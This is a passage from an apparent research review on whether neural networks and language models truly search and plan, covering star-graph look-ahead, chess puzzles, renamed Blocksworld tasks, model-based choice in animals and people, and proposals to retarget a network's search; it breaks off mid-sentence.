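These ceilings mostly measure whether training finds a procedure, not whether the network could carry it out. Xu and colleagues showed this by teaching models the procedure directly, training them to write the path back from the target to the first node. The language models converged within about 20 training updates and had an average skill of at least 0.99 at m = 20. Writing out the path makes the task much easier because each forward pass needs to find only one more node.

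They then gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training answers, until it had to give the first node immediately. With two branches, it reached a skill of 1.00 at m = 6. The same eight layers can carry out six steps in a single pass, twice as many as the network learned from final answers alone. So failure at some depth after ordinary training doesn't show that a network has too few layers for the look-ahead.

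Outsiders can't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and tested it with prompts instead. With three solved examples, its average skill was 0.99 at m = 3 and m = 4, 0.82 at m = 5 and 0.63 at m = 6. It beat guessing at m = 7 but not at m = 8. Without examples, the averages from m = 3 to m = 6 were 0.96, 0.86, 0.46 and 0.19, and the researchers put the ceiling at five.

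That last ceiling depends on how strict the test is. At m = 6 without examples, GPT-5.4 scored above chance for all five branch counts. Its skill scores correspond to about 207 correct answers out of 500, more than seven standard deviations above the roughly 138 expected from guessing. The model did not pass the test at any single branch count, but with ten branches it was one correct answer short. A test that pooled the five results would have put the ceiling at six or higher. GPT-5.4, in a version from March 2026, is also the newest model tested, so later models may well get further.

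GPT-5.4's performance declines over several steps of look-ahead, while the fine-tuned models drop from near-perfect to chance in one step. So even in star graphs, heuristics are hard to defend as an explanation because the branches look alike and the test puzzles are new, not because of the shape of the curve.

### Beyond the training depth

A model trained only at m = 5 might have learned the fixed rule "take the node four before the target". At m = 4, this rule would lead to the source, which is never the answer. Xu and colleagues took each fine-tuned model at the hardest setting it had solved and tested it at depths from 3 to 10. All were nearly perfect up to their training depth. The models trained at m = 5 therefore can't be relying on the fixed rule and must have some way of stopping at the right node.

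Most of the models also succeeded on longer branches than they had trained on. Qwen 3-32B beat guessing up to m = 8, even though models trained directly at depths 6, 7 and 8 never did. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4o. The abstract gives eight steps as the overall limit, but according to the results section, GPT-4o succeeded four steps beyond its training depth of five, which would be nine.

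When problems needed more steps of look-ahead, some models scored well below chance, so they weren't guessing among the source's neighbours. Many of their wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. A network that traces back from the target and stops too early would make this mistake. One that compares branches from the source would be more likely to pick the wrong neighbour. The errors therefore suggest that these models trace back from the target, which is look-ahead but not search in the strict sense.

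Qwen 2.5-7B was trained at m = 3 and was the one model that didn't generalize to longer branches. Although 95% of its errors were on the correct branch, the rule "take the node two before the target" would produce the same kind of error at m = 4. The errors therefore can't show whether the model used a general procedure but stopped too early, or a rule that always takes two steps.

Xu and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the input contributes to the computation at another. In the small transformer, they measured the share of the final position's attention to edges that went to edges on the correct path. If attention were spread evenly over the graph, this share would be 1/k. It was close to 1/k at m = 4, where the model failed, and well above it at m = 3 with three to five branches, where the model succeeded. With four or five branches,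 the early layers attended to the target and later layers to edges progressively nearer the source, as we'd expect if the network traces back from the target. With two branches, the share stayed at about one half despite perfect accuracy, and the researchers suggest that the network follows one branch and uses elimination. Attention patterns are weaker evidence than changing the activations and observing the answer, because they only show where information could have come from.

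### Cues that don't disappear with depth

Star graphs are unusual in having so few cues. In less symmetric problems, a heuristic can stay above chance at any depth because its cue doesn't depend on the length of the route. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of a four-layer transformer to decide which of two nodes could be reached from a starting node. The routes had three to six steps in training and seven to twelve in the harder test. Several versions were about equally accurate at the training depths but differed widely beyond them. On the longer routes, the two versions that fed their output vectors back in as input for several rounds did best, and the one that wrote out a proof before answering did worst.

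To find out why, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of puzzles with the same route and answer, but with one or two irrelevant edges pointing to a different candidate. Moving these edges strongly affected the version that answered directly and the one that produced only meaningless pause tokens before answering. Both had learned to prefer the candidate with fewer incoming edges, which was more often correct in training. The version that wrote proofs used a similar cue to choose its first step. The researchers had designed the puzzles to have no superficial cues, but their method of generating graphs still produced these.

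*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a way to measure how much such cues raise accuracy. In its network, information can travel only one link per processing step. After one step, the network can't determine whether two nodes twelve links apart are connected, so without cues it should be right about half the time. But when the training also rewarded correct answers at intermediate steps, accuracy on these questions was 65% to 70% after a single step. The excess over 50% must come from a statistical shortcut.

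### Mates in one to five

Chess puzzles also come sorted by depth. In a mate in n, the solver can force checkmate with n of their own moves. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested BT4, a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero network, on puzzles from the chess site Lichess. BT4 chose its moves without any external tree search. (Most of the paper examines the network's internal computation.)

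| Puzzle | Positions | Accuracy | Ratio to the previous accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 20,000 | 0.996 | – |
| Mate in 2 | 20,000 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Mate in 3 | 20,000 | 0.890 | 0.918 |
| Mate in 4 | 20,000 | 0.776 | 0.872 |
| Mate in 5 | 5,000 | 0.707 | 0.911 |

The ratios in the last column fall from 0.974 to 0.872 and then rise to 0.911. They would be constant if each extra move carried the same risk of error. Sampling error is too small to explain the rise, since it's about 0.01 for the last ratio and less for the one before.

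The meaning of the ratios depends on whether BT4 had to find the whole line or only the first move, which isn't specified in the description of the test in Lin and colleagues' appendix. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after one correct move and a reply. If BT4 had to find the whole line, the ratio of 0.911 is therefore a rough estimate of how often it finds the first move of a mate in five, assuming the positions it reaches are as hard as ordinary mates in four. On that scoring, first moves would seem easier to find in mates in five than in mates in four. If only the first move counts, the accuracies are the success rates for first moves, and they fall with each increase in depth.

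The longer puzzles differ from the shorter ones in more than depth. Longer mates are probably rarer in the games a network trains on, so it would have fewer chances to learn their patterns. They were also scarcer among the puzzles, which is why the last set is only a quarter the size of the others. The number of possible continuations grows too. A mate in five involves five moves and four replies, so at 35 legal moves per position there are about 8 × 10¹³ such sequences, compared with 35 for a mate in one. In star graphs, by contrast, we can increase the depth without adding branches.

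The selection of puzzles may also matter, because long mates in puzzle collections may be unusually forcing, such as a series of checks with only one legal reply to each. That would make the deepest set easier than its length suggests, and might explain the rise in the last ratio. A solver could also often find the first move of such a mate by preferring checks, without seeing the mate, so the length of the mate is not necessarily the look-ahead depth.

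The same curve could come from a network with no look-ahead or from one that looks ahead but sometimes follows a line incorrectly. Without look-ahead, the network would need stored patterns that pick the right move in 97% of mates in two and 71% of mates in five, which is plausible if shorter mates were more common in its training data. Running a chess network with only two or three layers on the same puzzles would be a useful comparison. If that network did nearly as well as BT4 on mates in five, most of BT4's success there would probably come from patterns that need little look-ahead.

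## What happens when a problem is disguised or altered?

A tester can disguise a problem by renaming its parts, which leaves the solution unchanged, so a model that searches should still find it. A tester can also alter a fact or a rule, which may change the solution. If it does, a model that searches should change its answer, while one that matches problems to familiar examples may repeat the original answer.

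### A small example of each

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in planning research. A hand rearranges blocks on a table one at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table beside them, and the goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. The left column below is the shortest plan. The right column is the same plan in Mystery Blocksworld, which uses unrelated words for everything:

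```
unstack C from A        feast C from A
put down C              succumb C
pick up A               attack A
stack A on C            overcome A from C
pick up B               attack B
stack B on A            overcome B from A
```

The example comes from the prompts that Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave to language models in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. The facts have new names too, so "C craves A" means that C is on top of A. The prompt lists which facts each action requires and which it makes true or false. Someone who had never heard of blocks could work out the plan from that list.

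An altered version of the problem uses the ordinary names but starts with C on the table instead of on A. The first two steps of the original plan are now impossible and unnecessary, so the right plan is its last four lines. A model that repeats the familiar plan will begin by unstacking C from A, even though C isn't on A. Forcing a detour on a network that has learned taxi routes is the same kind of change.

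### From Mystery Blocksworld to random strings

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues (2022) introduced Mystery Blocksworld as one of a set of tests in *PlanBench*. At the time, most claims about planning in language models rested on common-sense tasks, where it's hard to tell planning from retrieval. Models did poorly on many of the new tests, including writing plans. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, later evaluations found that ordinary chat models scored close to zero on Mystery Blocksworld, while *reasoning models*, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, scored 20% to 30%.

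Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on 300 puzzles with four blocks each:

| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 81% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 96% | 35% |

In an early test, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, gave the renamed Blocksworld problem to a language model that they had trained to plan, but not on this version. None of its plans worked. The model tended to ignore the new description and write actions from the original version.

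Newer models do much better, even on far larger problems. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used up to 477 blocks, with some plans running to over a thousand steps. They wrote 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of planning problem and gave each model one attempt per task, without tools. A program checked the plans. They then replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. The paper's current version includes models from 2026:

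| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional search program that won part of a planning competition in 2023, does equally well whatever names a problem uses, as we'd expect of a searcher. Gemini 3.1 Pro does almost as well with random strings as with ordinary names, and some of the remaining gap may be chance. In one of the eight groups of tasks, it solved four more with random strings than with ordinary names, and Gemini 3 Pro also gained four in a different group. Random strings probably don't make planning easier, so differences of a few tasks per group don't mean much when each model gets only one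 attempt.

A model might also recognize a disguised problem. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight problems from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but never the other four. The disguise lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 on the problems it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the others. If its score depended on recognizing the problem, it should have dropped more on the problems it didn't recognize.

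Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more before answering when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. So the disguise still made the problems harder, but the model mostly made up for this with extra computation. These results make it very unlikely that the model's planning depends on familiar names. They don't measure how much it can plan within a single forward pass, because it could write things down over thousands of passes.

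### How much the choice of names matters

Renaming would be a simpler test if all unfamiliar names were equally hard. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 20 sets of names on QwQ-32B and found very large differences:

| Words for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
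| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

The planning problem is the same in every row, so the model's ability to search can't explain the differences by itself. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words with a coherent meaning of their own, like the gardening terms, are harder to reinterpret. The cooking terms fit this explanation less well, since the model did about as well with them as with nonsense words.

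Given the random strings in the last row, QwQ-32B recognized the problem as Blocksworld, translated the strings and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that its training data contained some version of Mystery Blocksworld, so a model may score well on a disguised problem because it remembers the disguise from training.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also found signs inside the model that it reinterprets renamed actions as it reasons. Its activations for the same action under different names became more alike, with the similarity levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. They averaged these later activations over the different sets of names and used them to steer the model early in its reasoning. This raised accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points at layer 40 (one-sided p = 0.021). The effect is small, and they tried several layers, so it's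 only modest evidence that the new representations help the model plan. In the earliest layers even random noise raised accuracy, perhaps because it weakened the words' usual meanings. If so, interference from those meanings causes part of the drop in accuracy after renaming.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and fact names replaced. It solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of them, respectively. Forty tasks are too few to measure the small changes between levels, but the overall drop is probably real.

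They attribute the drop to malformed actions and actions whose requirements weren't met. A model that searched with a faulty understanding of the renamed rules would make such errors, and so would one that imitated the form of a plan without searching. The errors suggest that the model had trouble with the transition model, but we can't tell from them whether it would have compared plans if it had understood the rules.

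### Chess with new starting positions and new rules

People already play altered versions of chess. In *Chess960*, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In *Horde*, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing them all instead of by checkmate.

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's moves in ordinary chess positions. They removed every training position that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. The network receives the current position and outputs a move in one forward pass, and nothing forces the move to be legal.

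All of the network's moves were legal on ordinary test positions, compared with 97.2% on boards with extra pieces and 96.5% on Chess960 starting positions. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal. So the network can't just be reproducing moves from positions in its training data. But search requires more than identifying legal moves.

Move quality is harder to judge because many positions have several good moves, so the fairest comparison uses puzzles with only one. The network found Stockfish's first choice in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of those with piece combinations it had never seen. On the boards full of knights it did so only 2% of the time, although many other moves may have been nearly as good there.

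Whole games were a harder test. The researchers entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, and also let it play people and programs on Lichess:

| Game | Legal moves in tournaments | Tournament place (of 6) | Lichess rating | Share of players it outranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 3rd | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 1571 | 42.9% |
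| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 1178 | 8.4% |

Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 tournament, so missing opening knowledge doesn't fully explain the network's drop to fifth place. On Lichess, the network did almost as well at Chess960 as at standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffled start handicaps them too, while Stockfish searches as usual. That's plausible, but they couldn't control who played the network, and the ratings for standard chess and Chess960 come from separate pools of players.

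In Horde, the network came last but still won some games. The paper's text gives 31 wins as White and 76 as Black, out of 250 games each, but its results table leaves only 45 wins for Black, so 76 is probably the total. Either way, the network plays Horde legally but badly, as we'd expect if it had learned rules for moving pieces and a sense of which captures are good, but couldn't work out a new strategy.

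### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial language model knows exactly which chess games it was trained on, so Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used a database of master games to estimate how familiar a position would be. They made three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position had occurred in at least 1,000 games. The less familiar ones came from ten random moves by each side and were absent from the database. For the third set, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

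The table gives the share of legal moves, when the models named each move by its start and end squares:

| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, showed the same decline. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% on familiar positions to 51.6% on random ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Some of Claude's failures were replies that hit a length limit, but even excluding those, it made illegal moves in 54.3% of the random positions.

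Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and checking a move against them should be no harder in an unfamiliar one. Their figures cast some doubt on this. The side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has to find a move that ends it. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and 0.9% of those without one, so nearly all its illegal moves in random positions came when it was in check. The other models still made more illegal moves in random positions than in familiar ones when checks were excluded, but the difference was smaller.

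The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues trained made only four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, all with *pinned* pieces, which can't move without exposing their own king. To see whether a move leaves the king under attack, a player has to consider the board after the move, so these errors may partly reflect poor one-step look-ahead and not just missing memories.

The quality of the moves fell too. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's best move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost 12 centipawns per move on familiar positions and 299 on random ones, about 25 times as many. With minimal reasoning, it lost about 16 times as many on random positions as on familiar ones.

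For comparison, Leela Chess Zero was run with tree search for two seconds per position. Its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets, a factor of 14. Its highest loss was probably on the random boards. If so, Leela, which certainly searches, declined by nearly the same proportion as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, though GPT-5's decline in centipawns is much larger. Some of the decline must come from harder positions, or from heuristics that guide the search less well on strange boards.

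Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 77% on familiar positions, 85% on positions after random moves and 65% on random boards. GPT-5 wrote about five times as much on the random boards as on the familiar positions, so its gain per token was much lower on the random boards. Pleiss and colleagues take this lower gain as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. That conclusion seems too strong, because a search program would also need more computation on harder positions, and reasoning helped most on the positions after random moves, which were missing from the database.

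### Controls for a fair test

When a model fails a disguised problem, a tester first needs to find out whether it understood the new names. The tester can ask it what a single action would do, or give it a translation of the names. If the model predicts the effects of single actions correctly but can't put a plan together, the difficulty is in the planning. If it gets those effects wrong, it might still search well with more accurate information about what each action does.

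Testing several sets of replacement names shows how much of a drop in performance comes from one unlucky choice. The replacements can be neutral or misleading, a distinction that *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) makes in its own version of Mystery Blocksworld. Comparing results for the two kinds helps separate the effect of losing useful names from the effect of adding misleading ones.

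Unusual names can also split into more tokens, which makes the text harder to read even if the planning is no harder. Testers can choose replacements with the same number of tokens as the originals. In chess, Pleiss and colleagues found the same decline in both notations they used for the models' answers. However, they didn't vary the notation for the positions, so strange boards may still have been harder to read.

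Altered problems also need a check on difficulty. It helps to run a program known to search on them, as the Leela comparison shows, and to match positions for checks and the number of legal moves. In chess, one can also mirror a position from left to right. If neither side can still castle, every line of play keeps its value, so the problem looks different but is exactly as hard.

A program known to search can also fail an altered problem. Stockfish can't play the chess variant Horde, because its goal of checkmate is built in and White has no king for Black to checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports other rules. A model that fails under new rules may therefore still search under the old ones.

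Even a model that passes both kinds of test may not be searching, because a broad rule can still work after many changes to the problem. Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This method works however the blocks are arranged or named, and it never requires comparing two plans. It gives the right plan for the six-step example above and for the altered version with C on the table.

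A tester can detect such a rule by using problems where it wastes steps. If A is already on C and only B still has to go on top, the shortest plan has two steps, picking up B and stacking it on A. The rule would first take A down and put it back, for six steps in all. A model that gives the two-step plan isn't following that rule, but it could be following a slightly better one that leaves correctly placed blocks alone.

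## Can the same computation serve a new goal?

A tester can also change only the goal and keep the problem's names, facts and rules the same. In the star graph with branches 5→7→4→3 and 5→2→6→1, moving the target from 3 to 1 changes the right first step from 7 to 2 but leaves the edges the same. A solver that searches can immediately use the same transition model for the new target. A policy that has only learned to reach 3 will keep answering 7 until it gets more training.

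Psychologists have used tests like this for decades on rats and people, whose methods of choosing also can't be observed directly. They call a method *model-based* if it uses a transition model to work out what each action leads to and how good that would be. A *model-free* method keeps a score for each action, raising it when the action turns out well and lowering it when it doesn't, but stores nothing about what the action leads to.

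### Devaluing a reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then repeatedly used lithium chloride to make some of the rats ill after eating pellets, and these rats came to eat fewer of them. The other rats were also made ill, but not after eating pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

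The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats couldn't learn by pressing that it now led to something unpleasant. A model-free score for pressing would date from when the pellets still tasted good, and nothing afterwards would have lowered it. The rats must therefore have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe a version with two levers and two flavours of pellet, where the experimenter spoils only one flavour. If the rat avoids only the lever for that flavour, a general loss of appetite can't explain the change. They also note that after extensive training, rats can stop responding to devaluation and keep pressing for food they no longer want. Before the devaluation, their pressing would have looked much the same under either method.

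Devaluation tests only one step of look-ahead. The rat has to know that the lever brings pellets, but it doesn't have to chain several steps or compare two plans.

### A choice with two steps

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea to two steps and tested it in about 200 trials per person. On each trial, the person chooses A or B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and state *b* 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. The person then chooses between two further options, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying out money.

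Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* by the rarer route, and wins. A model-free chooser becomes more likely to choose A again because it led to a win. A model-based chooser concludes that *b* is worth visiting and switches to B, which usually leads there.

To put numbers on this, let each state have just one option, and let every score start at 0.5. After a win, a score moves a fifth of the way to 1, which makes it 0.6, and after a loss it drops to 0.4. The model-free chooser updates the score of A, and the model-based chooser updates the score of the state it reached. After the win in *b*, the model-based values are

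A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

so A is now 0.04 behind. The table gives A's lead over B after each possible outcome of choosing A. The last column mixes the two methods, with a weight of 61% on the model-free values.

| Transition and result | Model-free | Model-based | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, win | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.077 |
| Rare, win | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.045 |
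| Common, loss | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.077 |
| Rare, loss | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.045 |

For the model-free chooser, winning instead of losing adds 0.20 to A's lead after either kind of transition. For the model-based chooser, it adds 0.08 after a common transition and subtracts 0.08 after a rare one. Statisticians call this an interaction between reward and transition, because the effect of reward depends on the transition. In the mixture, winning adds 0.15 to A's lead after a common transition and 0.09 after a rare one.

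The 17 people Daw and colleagues tested behaved like the mixture. Winning made them more likely to repeat their choice (p < 10⁻⁸), and the interaction was also significant (p < 0.00005), though it was clearly positive in only 10 of the 17. When the researchers fitted a combination of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) also found a mixture of methods in this task.

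Only the pattern of someone's choices in this task can show whether they use a model-free or a model-based method, because the two methods win about equally often. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-free program won on 55.8% of trials and the best model-based program on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning brought no gain in this task.

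### Storing expected future states

A system can adapt to new rewards without using a transition model when it chooses. It can store how often each state tends to lead to each other state later, and combine these expectations with each state's current reward. Peter Dayan proposed this method, the *successor representation*, in 1993. It is a precise form of the cached predictions described earlier.

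*Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let r be the list of rewards in each state, and let T be a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the system's current policy. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of each state is then the reward available now, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

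Here I is the identity matrix, which stands for the present state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines each entry of M as the expected number of future visits to a state, with later visits discounted. A system can learn M directly from experience, without storing T.

Take a route with three states, X → Y → Z, where the trip ends, and let γ be 0.9. Then M is

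```
          X      Y      Z
from X    1      0.9    0.81
from Y    0      1      0.9
from Z    0      0      1
```

If the reward at Z is 10 and the other states have no reward, starting at X is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A system that can either start at X or take a guaranteed reward of 5 should start at X. If the reward at Z drops to 2, the same row of M gives 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, and the system correctly takes the 5 without any new experience of the route.

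Now suppose the reward is 10 again but the link from Y to Z is closed. The system discovers the closure on trips that begin at Y, and changes the row for Y to 0, 1, 0. The row for X still has 0.81 under Z, because no trip has begun at X since the closure. The system therefore values X at 8.1 and turns down the 5, although X is now worth nothing. A system that searched would trace the route from X to Y, find that it ends there, and take the 5.

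The devaluation and two-step tests change only the rewards, so a successor representation can pass both. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that researchers traditionally counted adaptation to either changed rewards or changed transitions as a sign of model-based learning.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested people on each kind of change. In the first experiment, 58 people played twenty short games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures, each sequence ending in a different reward, and said which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences. In some games the final rewards had swapped places, and in others the second pictures now led to each other's final pictures. Both changes made the other starting picture the better one, by the same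 amount.

A model-free learner should not adapt to swapped rewards or swapped transitions, because it never sees the starting pictures again. A planner should adapt equally well to both, and a pure successor representation should adapt only to swapped rewards. People adapted to both, but more to swapped rewards (p < 0.01), and they took longer to answer after swapped transitions. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people combine a successor representation with some model-based computation.

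Swapped transitions might be harder to learn than swapped rewards. Their second experiment, in which people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, therefore included a case where only the rewards changed. The new rewards changed which choice was best halfway along the route. M records where the old choices led, so a successor representation should fail here too. This also limits how well it can serve new goals. If the old routes never passed through the new goal, M has a zero for it, and a reward there adds nothing to the value of the starting point.

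### Rules that imitate a planner

Even the two-step pattern can come from a rule that has no expectations about future states. Akam and colleagues simulated a simplified task in which the common transitions happen 80% of the time. One state pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two states change places every so often. The following rule does well:

- After a win in *a* or a loss in *b*, choose A.
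- After a win in *b* or a loss in *a*, choose B.

Someone who has just chosen A and follows this rule will stay after a common win, switch after a rare win, switch after a common loss and stay after a rare loss. These are the planner's choices in all four rows of the table above, but the rule contains no record of which option leads to which state. An ordinary model-free learner can acquire it by treating the last trial's result as a cue and keeping a separate score for each option after each cue. Another of their programs also behaves much like a planner. It keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward, and always makes the same choice when a given state is better.

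In the simplified task, the interaction appears even in the plain model-free program, which doesn't use transitions. While *a* is the better state, choosing A leads to a common transition and a win on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials, and choosing B does so on only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. A common win is four times as likely after the right choice as after the wrong one, whereas a rare win has a 4% chance after the right choice and 16% after the wrong one. A program that has learned anything already favours the right choice, so it repeats its choice more often after common wins than after rare ones. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the analysis can correct for this by including whether each choice was the right one, but that correction doesn't expose the cue-based rule.

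Changing the transitions distinguishes a planner from a model that follows a memorized rule. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which A sometimes starts leading mostly to *b*, and B to *a*. The rule "after a win in *a*, choose A" then usually leads to the wrong state, while a planner only has to update its transition model to choose well.

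Akam and colleagues expect such rules mainly in heavily trained animals, which have had many chances to notice what predicts a reward. Neural networks often train on millions of examples, so they may be even more likely to learn such rules.

### Retargeting a network's search

Researchers can also try to change a network's goal from inside. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* (2022) as a way to make AI systems safe. He assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process, which can work towards any goal it is given. He also assumes that the AI will have internal concepts that match the ones people would want to use as its goal, such as what its user intends. Researchers would then find the search process and the concept they want, and set that concept as the search's target.

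If this worked, it would be strong evidence for search, because a stored policy has no separate goal to replace. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a network may well search without being retargetable to a new goal. It might compare only ten plans, in which case most of the work would be coming up with those ten. If training rewarded only one goal, he expects that the process for generating plans would be full of heuristics specific to that goal.

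A small example with A* shows the problem. A* always extends the path with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. Suppose a corridor runs two squares to the left of the start and ten to the right, and the stored estimate is the distance to the usual goal at the right-hand end. If we move the goal to the left-hand end but keep the old estimate, the first square on the right scores 1 + 9 = 10, as does every square after it, while the first on the left scores 1 + 11 = 12. The search therefore goes through all ten squares on the right before trying the left. With a corrected estimate, the first square on the left scores 1 + 1 = 2, and the search goes straight to the goal. A network with room for only five such steps in a forward pass would never reach the new goal with the old estimate, even though it was searching.

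Wentworth replied that good heuristics often depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, A* can use the straight-line distance to any target as its estimate, ignoring the walls, and this distance is easy to compute for a new target. He also expects a search process to call itself on many smaller problems while solving a large one, which would make training more likely to keep it general. Shah accepted that a network could work this way but expected most systems to depend heavily on the domains they were trained on.

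Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish. Someone who wanted it to end up with as many pawns as possible could keep its search but would have to discard its heuristics for winning and its tables of solved endgames. Finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take another round of learning. This seems right for systems that train on one goal. For them, success at retargeting is evidence of search, but failure may only mean that the heuristics didn't change along with the goal.

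### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried a simple form of retargeting in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network they studied has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which pass information between neighbouring parts of an image. Its input is a picture of a maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese, and it chooses the mouse's next move. Other researchers had trained it on 100,000 mazes with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

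When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead. In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes split and the cheese was outside its usual region, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was short, even after controlling for the length of the route. A solver that compares routes by length would not use straight-line distance, so the network's choice between the two destinations seems to depend partly on a visual cue.

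About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high values wherever the cheese was. They tested this in 200 mazes by activation patching, which here meant replacing the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% shows that the channels carry more than the position of the cheese.

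The researchers then set a single activation in one channel to a high value, as if the cheese were at that point. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the cheese out of the maze, chose a target square, and computed

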